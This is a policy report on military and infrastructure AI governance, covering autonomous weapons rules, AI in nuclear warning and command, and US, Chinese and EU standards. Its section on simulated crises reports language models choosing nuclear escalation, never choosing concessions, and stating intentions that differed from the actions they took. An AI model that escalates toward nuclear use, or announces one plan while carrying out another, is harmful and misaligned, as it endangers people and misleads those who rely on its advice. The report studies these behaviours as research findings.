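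Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to build and supply drones and robots across the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, and each service would set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is not yet operational. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorize a new unified command, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

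The command's approved mission is to field cheap unmanned weapons quickly and at scale. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so it would cover this one, but the mission creates pressure to speed up testing, the slowest part of the process. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

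### Senator Kelly's two bills

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own, but a statute would bind it until Congress changed the law. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, pursued such a statute through two bills in June 2026. He wrote one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and he added a provision to the other, the annual defence authorization bill, to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

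The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. The draft's section on autonomy mostly follows a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but also includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The section would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what that requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

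These records would supply much of the evidence missing from the dispute over Lavender. The supervision requirement is harder to apply. Armies most want drones that can keep flying after jamming cuts their link, but nobody can supervise or take control of a drone while the link is down. Congress or the Pentagon would have to decide whether a built-in time limit or an automatic abort would satisfy the requirement.

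Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, with the parties still divided over total spending and Iran. If Congress does not pass it before the new session opens on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Their prospects might then improve, because Democrats won both chambers and Reed is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

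### Can a supplier set the limits?

The American AI company Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. When Anthropic refused, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using its chatbot, Claude. Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

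In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during its review. These interim rulings concerned how the government may treat a company that refuses its terms, and did not establish that a supplier can control how the military uses a product.

Trump's June memorandum weakened the suppliers' position further. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. They must also be able to bring in models from several suppliers quickly.

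The memorandum does not expressly forbid contract clauses that rule out autonomous weapons, but it prevents suppliers from enforcing them in the most direct way, by switching the product off. It is also unclear how the memorandum applies to a model trained to refuse certain requests, since the Pentagon might regard a refusal as preventing use. A supplier could still sue for breach of contract, but it may never learn of a breach on a classified network.

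The dispute suggests that a supplier's terms restrain a military only while the military accepts them and has no good alternative. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have covered only Anthropic's products, and the military could have built the same weapon with another company's model.

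### China's five traits

China has supported limits on autonomous weapons since 2018, when it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper for the CCW talks that year listed five basic characteristics of such weapons, and a second paper in 2022 used the same five to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

| Trait | Meaning in China's papers | A change that avoids it |
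|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough payload and means to kill | Use a non-lethal payload |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Have a person take part in one stage |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | Add an abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Program it to attack only certain targets |
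| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Freeze the software before use |

If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies. A drone that searches a town for armed men and kills them without human approval is lethal and autonomous. But if its software stays fixed during the mission, it lacks the fifth trait and a ban would not cover it. An abort button would also exempt it, even if nobody had time to press it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks.

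The 2022 paper is not quite clear on this point. It says the traits "include but not limited to" the five it lists, which leaves room for China to add others. But it does not say that one trait is enough, so most analysts take it to require all five.

China's papers define acceptable weapons so strictly, and banned ones so narrowly, that many weapons would fit neither category. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must comply with the laws of war and always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A drone that selects its own target and cannot receive an abort command while its link is jammed fails this test, but the ban would cover it only if it also had the other traits of an unacceptable weapon. The papers do not explain what rule would apply to a drone without those traits.

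This ambiguity lets China support a ban in principle and still develop most of the weapons that the United States is developing. The word "appropriate" in the US directive gives the US military similar freedom. An agreement that humans must stay involved, such as the Shenzhen understanding, could therefore mean very different things in practice.

### What the Chinese military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so most evidence about its AI comes from purchases, exhibitions and technical writing. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that civilian companies and universities supply the PLA alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers.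 The awards are good evidence of what the PLA wants and who sells to it, but they do not show that a product worked, that a combat unit received it, or that it can attack without human approval.

Reuters reported in October 2025 on tenders, patents and research papers that suggest a move towards more autonomous systems. One tender, from November 2024, sought robot dogs that could scout together and clear explosives. The state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle, the P60, that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

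| Claim about the PLA | Basis |
|---|---|
| It buys AI products for military use | Documented in contract notices |
| It wants robots and drones that coordinate with one another | Documented in tenders, patents and official displays |
| Norinco's vehicle can operate by itself | The manufacturer's claim |
| Combat units have such systems in regular service | Inferred; public evidence is thin |
| It would let a weapon choose human targets without approval | Inferred from doctrine and technical research; no public order shows it |

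Chinese officials have publicly committed to human control of weapons, and some Chinese specialists appear to share Western doubts about the technology. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The articles do not show whether the PLA has delayed or cancelled any weapon because of these worries.

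## AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. It works in five steps, and AI could contribute to each.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites look for the heat of missile engines, and radars later track the warheads | Pick out a faint launch among clouds, fires and reflected sunlight |
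| Warning assessment | Officers combine the readings with intelligence and judge whether an attack is under way | Classify the event, estimate its targets and attach a confidence score |
| Advice to leaders | Commanders brief the leader and present options | Summarise intelligence, draft options and predict the enemy's response |
| Authorisation | The leader decides and proves their identity | Check the identity or, at the extreme, give the order |
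| Transmission | The order travels to missile, submarine and bomber crews | Route messages around damaged links and detect forged ones |

A ban on AI giving the launch order affects only the fourth step. A president might be told that 200 missiles will land in 15 minutes and be shown three options for a reply. If software detected and counted the missiles and drafted the options, the president would still make the decision, but would have no other source of facts. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and detection, assessment and briefing use up much of that time.

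The US military wants AI in these earlier steps. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, but it could also lead the military to expect an answer sooner.

### Why most alerts would be false

Real attacks are far rarer than equipment faults, so false alarms can outnumber real ones by even more than in an industrial plant. Suppose that in a hypothetical warning system, one assessment in a million concerns a real attack, the system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events.

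In a million assessments, the system would correctly detect 0.99 attacks on average and raise about 1,000 false alerts. The chance that an alert is real is therefore:

0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Perfect detection would hardly change this result, because almost all the alerts come from harmless events. A second sensor helps far more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. For example, radar might be used to check a satellite's alert, because sunlight that confuses an infrared camera does not affect radar. The table assumes that every sensor has the same error rates and that an alert requires all of them to agree.

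| Sensors that must agree | Real attacks detected | False alerts per million assessments | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | About 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, independent | 98% | About 1 | 49.5% |
| Three, independent | 97% | About 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Two, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 98% | About 100 | 1% |

The last row matters most for AI. If the same model interprets both sensors, or two models learned from the same simulated attacks, both readings may be wrong in the same way, and most of the benefit of the second sensor disappears. Requiring both sensors to agree also delays a warning and means missing slightly more real attacks.

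The chance of an attack also rises in a crisis. If one assessment in 1,000 concerned a real attack, an alert from a single sensor would be real about half the time. Officers would be right to take such an alert more seriously, but they would also be more likely to believe a false one. Nobody can measure these rates well, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack and so there is no training data from a real one.

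### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not trust the new system. Ground radars found no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

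Petrov's judgment depended on knowledge from outside the warning system. A model trained on simulated launches might have classified the five signals as launches, consistent with its training, and still been wrong about the attack. But training on enough unusual reflections might have prevented the alarm.

The evidence for Petrov's story is limited. It became public in the 1990s, mainly through interviews with Petrov and the recollections of a retired Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev, and the full Soviet records remain closed. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and several other people would have had to believe the alarm before anyone fired. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that the Soviet Union would never have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, though Russia had an interest in saying so. The case is good evidence that a warning system can fail badly,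 but weaker evidence that Petrov prevented a nuclear war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two experiments in 2026 tested how language models might behave at the advice step. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

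| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

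The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars began with such an accident, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The models played to win against one another, with no human players for comparison. The deadline games also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

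*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test and collected many more answers. The researchers, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, then varied the country making the decision and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers.

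In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM. Every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. Nuclear choices averaged 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

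The models' inconsistency is a stronger reason not to rely on them. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. But consistency does not make a model safe, because Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

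The two experiments measured different things, so their apparently conflicting results on how readily models use nuclear weapons may not conflict. A model playing a game has many chances to escalate. Even if it chose nuclear use on only 1.9 percent of turns, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, assuming its choices were independent. The model may also face an opponent who escalated first.

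The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, used only English prompts, and offered fixed options that left out choices such as private negotiation. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis prompts, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Neither experiment tested a working military system, which would have its own instructions, data and safeguards that could affect the results. For example, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple changes curbed escalation in a wargame, though it tested only one small model without safety training.

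### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed the authorisation step when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Each government published its own account.

| Account | On nuclear weapons | On military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They stressed developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
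| Chinese readout | The leaders "stressed the need" for the same thing, in the same words | No such sentence |
| Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's overview | The leaders "affirmed the need", again in the same words | They stressed "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

*Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (White House, 2024) gives the American wording. *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (Pekingnology, 2024) reproduces the main Chinese readout, and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) gives the spokesperson's version. The wordings differ slightly, but both governments clearly accepted the central phrase. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by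 APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

The statement is a political commitment. The two governments issued summaries of a conversation rather than a signed treaty, so neither could bring a legal claim if the other abandoned it. They did not define "human control", which leaves open whether a leader can decide in advance by switching on a system that would launch later under certain conditions. They also did not mention sensors, warning assessment, advice or transmission, or say how either side would check compliance.

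France and Britain have made a wider pledge to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" would cover warning and advice. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used nearly the same wording for the president's decisions, so the Lima statement was narrower than existing American policy.

It is unclear whether either government has restated the Lima commitment since Trump returned to office. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 comes closest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and "involved" is weaker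 than "control". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted AI in general to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### American law and Chinese doctrine

Congress put a related policy into law a month after the Lima meeting, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The law therefore covers authorisation and transmission better than it covers warning. It is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and prohibits no particular use of AI.

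China has not published a comparable law. It has declared that it will never use nuclear weapons first and will keep only a minimal deterrent, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes. A state that only retaliates can in principle wait until a warhead explodes, so it has less need for fast automated warning. But the Pentagon believes China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch a counterstrike before incoming warheads land, and expects it to hold many of its weapons at higher readiness by 2030. A promise not to strike first does not settle whether a satellite alert counts as the enemy's first strike. If it does, a false alarm could lead China's leaders to start a nuclear war while believing they were retaliating.

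### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the Lima statement but goes further. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. Such resolutions do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

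The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China did not vote against it, but the UN's summary does not list the abstaining countries or give China's reasons.

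The American reason for its vote on the nuclear command resolution must also be partly inferred. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to a companion resolution on military AI, which the delegation feared would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. The same objection probably explains its vote on nuclear command, since American policy already requires human control. France and Britain voted against the nuclear resolution even though it quotes their own pledge, so a vote against it is poor evidence that a government wants machines to make the decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised some form of human control.

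The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. In that autumn's debate, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India said on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Coverage of the debate does not record a new vote on nuclear command, so the 2025 vote remains the clearest evidence of governments' positions.

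At a UN conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under full human control, ETV Bharat reported in Telugu on 5 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

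## How American, Chinese and European standards differ

Suppose a city installs an AI system that decides how long the lights stay green at 400 junctions. A simple device in each roadside cabinet stops crossing roads from getting a green light at the same time, but the AI can still do harm. If a dirty camera makes a full road look empty, the AI may hold that road at red for ten minutes while an ambulance waits in the queue.

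The table shows what the operator of such a system must do, and what changes if the AI controls part of the city's power supply instead.

| Stage | United States | China | European Union, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Meet the general rules for signals or power; no federal AI test | If designated as critical, build in security measures and vet key staff | If designated as critical, use a system whose supplier has shown that it complies; assign trained people to oversee it |
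| During use | Keep meeting those rules; in Montana, write a risk policy | Keep network logs for six months; assess security every year | Monitor the AI, keep its logs for six months, and suspend it if it endangers people |
| After an accident | Report major power failures; no general federal duty to report a signal failure | Report serious incidents within an hour; analyse the causes afterwards | Tell the supplier and the regulator at once; the supplier files a report within 2 to 15 days |

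### The European Union

Unlike the United States and China, the EU has a general law on AI safety, the AI Act. The act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

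The line between high-risk and exempt systems is hard to draw in practice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a program that only analyses traffic flows. On the power grid, they treat software that looks for anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns as high-risk, but exempt very similar software that flags anomalies for an operator to check. They also exempt demand forecasts, and even forecasts of imbalances that the Commission concedes could affect the grid's stability.

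Under this reading, a demand forecast that drifts until shortfalls become far more common would fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission wrote the draft in May, before the new definition, so it may have to reconsider some of these examples. Its guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

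The draft also limits the category to operators that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive. Two cities could therefore run identical traffic software, but only one would have to follow the high-risk rules. Governments can keep the designation confidential, and a designated operator can require a compliant product in its contract without revealing its status.

The supplier does most of the work required before a system is used. The supplier must manage foreseeable risks, check the training data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure, the supplier normally assesses whether it has met these requirements itself, with no outside inspector. A city that builds its own controller also takes on the supplier's duties.

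The operator must follow the instructions and assign overseers with the training and authority to do the job. The act requires a design that lets the overseers understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. During use, the operator monitors the system and the supplier must collect performance data. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendment kept this monitoring duty but replaced a planned mandatory template with guidance, due by September 2027.

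If the delayed ambulance's patient died, the city would have to inform the supplier and the regulator immediately. The supplier would then have at most 10 days to report the death if the AI caused it, even indirectly. The limit is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure and 15 days for other serious incidents. The supplier must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. These requirements would help most after a failure as poorly explained as the Verizon outage.

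None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The amendment moved their starting date for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarifies a grace period for older systems. In general, the act covers a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch products before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

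The EU's revised product liability directive lets people harmed by defective products, including software, claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. An army base could use an AI system to run its private power network without following the act, but the act would apply if a designated city utility used the same product. Because the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, it can cover a private contractor's military work but not a civilian service run by an army.

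### The United States

No federal law requires a city to test an AI traffic controller before using it. States must adopt or closely match a federal manual that specifies what signals mean and where they go, but the manual has no safety test for a learned program that sets green times. NERC's mandatory standards cover the high-voltage electric grid. State commissions usually regulate private companies' local lines, while a city-owned utility may answer mainly to the city. CISA's and NIST's advice on AI is voluntary.

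The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires an operator to write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The section sets no deadline, and a plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements is enough.

The original version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. They mainly wanted to protect people's right to use computers from state restrictions. A city in Montana can therefore start using traffic AI before deciding what to do if it fails.

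A power company must report major disturbances to the Department of Energy, within an hour in the most urgent cases. A city whose traffic lights delayed an ambulance might not have to file a federal report. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate road accidents, but it chooses its cases and can only recommend changes. The patient's family could sue in a state court, though many states protect cities from lawsuits over policy choices. A court might find the city immune for deciding to buy the AI but liable for failing to clean the camera.

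The US federal government opposes broad AI rules. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access could help a utility prepare for new kinds of attack, but the utility does not have to test its own AI in return.

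Trump has also tried to limit state laws on AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither measure is a statute, and reports EPIC's argument that the administration cannot override state law without Congress.

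The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would hardly affect the traffic operator. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and a traffic controller needs far less. The original text also left states free to regulate the organisations that use AI. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A state could therefore probably restore Montana's shutdown rule under either version.

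### China

China regulates the city's system mainly as a matter of network security. Bird & Bird's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law* traces this approach to the original 2016 law, which established the principle of "cyberspace sovereignty" and the protection of critical information infrastructure. Regulations issued in 2021 require the ministries for energy, transport and other sectors to designate the facilities this protection covers.

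| Document | Is it binding? | Effect on the traffic operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, amended from January 2026 | Yes | General security duties and fines; its AI article gives operators no specific duty |
| Critical-infrastructure regulations, 2021 | Yes, for designated operators | Security measures, vetting of key staff, yearly assessments |
| Incident-reporting measures, November 2025 | Yes | One-hour report for serious incidents at designated facilities, and a later analysis of causes |
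| Science and technology ethics review measures, December 2023 | Yes, for research and development | Review of risky systems during development |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | No | Advice on human control and fallback methods |

A designated operator must plan its security measures alongside the infrastructure, before the infrastructure is used, and put its top manager in charge of them. It should give priority to secure and trustworthy products, and any purchase that could affect national security must pass a government review. These rules cover a hacked traffic controller better than one that misreads a snow-covered road. A company could pass the yearly security assessment without anyone checking how its AI behaves in snow.

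The amended Cybersecurity Law did not fill this gap. Some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Jiang (2025), in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, reports that the new article supports research, training data and computing power, and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring. These are instructions to the state, and the detailed duties may come from the energy and transport ministries, since Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as part of a move towards separate rules for each sector.

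China's new maximum fine is 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to Lusheng Law Firm. The heaviest fines apply when critical infrastructure loses its main functions, according to National Law Review. The EU's maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though member states may decide not to fine public bodies. A large Chinese grid company could easily afford its fine. Its managers may have more to fear from the law's personal fines and from losing their jobs.

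The ethics review measures address AI more directly. They require a second review by outside experts when developers build highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose safety or health risks. A traffic or grid controller that uses machine learning could well qualify. But the measures cover research and development, so a city that buys a finished product may never need its own review.

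China's clearest advice on operating AI is in the voluntary framework. The 2024 edition advises users in critical sectors to keep AI under human control, avoid relying entirely on it, and be able to switch quickly to manual or conventional methods. It also suggests recording the cases in which people reject the AI's decisions. This would help show whether people really check those decisions before approving them. The EU's operator duties do not specifically require such a record.

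### Ethics, security and institutions

Ethical differences matter most for the cameras, because a camera that counts cars can also photograph faces. The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using facial recognition for untargeted searches. The European Commission's draft gives the example of scanning everyone in a city centre over a weekend to look for possible offenders. Chinese law allows cameras in public places to identify people when public security requires it and signs warn them. It puts more weight on social order and less on anonymity. The United States has no national rule on police facial recognition, although some cities restrict it.

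The timing of traffic lights also raises ethical questions, but people within each country disagree about them more than governments do. A program that saves 10,000 drivers five seconds each saves nearly 14 hours in total. If it also makes 200 pedestrians each wait another minute, they lose 3.3 hours in total. Someone has to decide whether that is fair, and the answer is not in any of the three sets of AI rules.

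The standards also differ on who may override an AI system, from an engineer in a control room to the national government. The AI Act gives this power to trained people working for the operator, while American operators mostly decide for themselves who has it. China's framework calls for human control, but its binding rules make the head of the organisation responsible for security. In a serious public-security emergency, the State Council may restrict network communications in an area.

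Security laws cause more direct clashes. Chinese organisations must cooperate when police and state security agencies seek data for their investigations, and may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. American agencies can use warrants and other orders to obtain data from American companies, including some data stored abroad. The AI Act lets European regulators demand a high-risk system's source code if other checks are not enough. European regulators investigating a Chinese supplier might therefore demand records that it needs Beijing's permission to hand over. China's amended Cybersecurity Law also applies more widely abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), so conflicts over jurisdiction could become more common.

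All three governments keep military systems apart from their civilian rules. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used for military purposes, the Pentagon has its own directive for weapons, and China leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission. This separation makes civilian rules easier to agree on, but it leaves a gap where a military base buys power from a civilian grid.

The institutions that interpret the rules also differ. In the EU, national authorities will supervise infrastructure AI, and a company can take a dispute to court. The amendment left these systems outside the exclusive powers of the EU's central AI Office, so supervision may vary among the 27 member states. In the United States, agencies, states and courts share the power to interpret the rules, and an election can change the federal position within months.

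China's Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, which controls the courts. The agency can act quickly, as regulators reportedly did when they froze robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage. But a foreign supplier is unlikely to persuade a court to overrule a decision that the party supports. Operators receive both their AI adoption targets and their safety orders from the same hierarchy, and no independent body can insist that safety comes first.

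### Are values the main obstacle?

The EU's rules for infrastructure are more like China's than like those of the United States. The EU and China both designate critical operators, impose legal duties on them and set short deadlines for reporting incidents, while the United States relies more on voluntary advice, scattered sector rules and lawsuits. The American position reflects distrust of regulation more than indifference to safety. People often argue that the United States and China cannot share AI standards because one values individual freedom and the other social stability, but if values were the main obstacle, the United States and the EU should have the most similar rules.

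The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects of many kinds of high-risk AI on fundamental rights, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but both provisions exempt infrastructure systems. Some of the EU's most distinctive rights protections therefore do not apply in the field where shared standards with China would be most useful.

Governments that distrust each other's values may write stricter rules on secrecy and data, so conflicts that look like security disputes could stem from differences in values. The two problems still need different solutions. Officials can agree on a test for a blocked camera without settling their differences over individual rights, which they can't negotiate away.

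The rules can differ more than their similar wording suggests. Montana's definition of an AI system, quoted in the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*, is almost the same as the AI Act's, but the duties attached to it are far weaker. China and the EU both require logs to be kept for at least six months, but China's requirement covers network activity and security events, while the EU's covers the AI's own operation. The EU's logs would help investigators find out why an AI kept a traffic light red. "Robustness" usually includes resistance to both faults and attacks, but China's binding rules concentrate on attacks.

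| Matter | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and a fallback | In the AI Act, China's framework and the allied guidance; only the AI Act makes human oversight a general legal duty for high-risk AI, and it lists a fallback as one option for robustness | Agreement on design, not on legal force |
| Military systems | All three have separate rules | Agreement |
| Robustness tests | Different faults and standards of proof | Translatable, with a shared test procedure |
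| Logs | Different events recorded | Translatable, with a shared list of events |
| Incident reports | Different thresholds and deadlines | Translatable, with a shared form |
| Facial recognition by traffic cameras | Different limits on police use | Real conflict |
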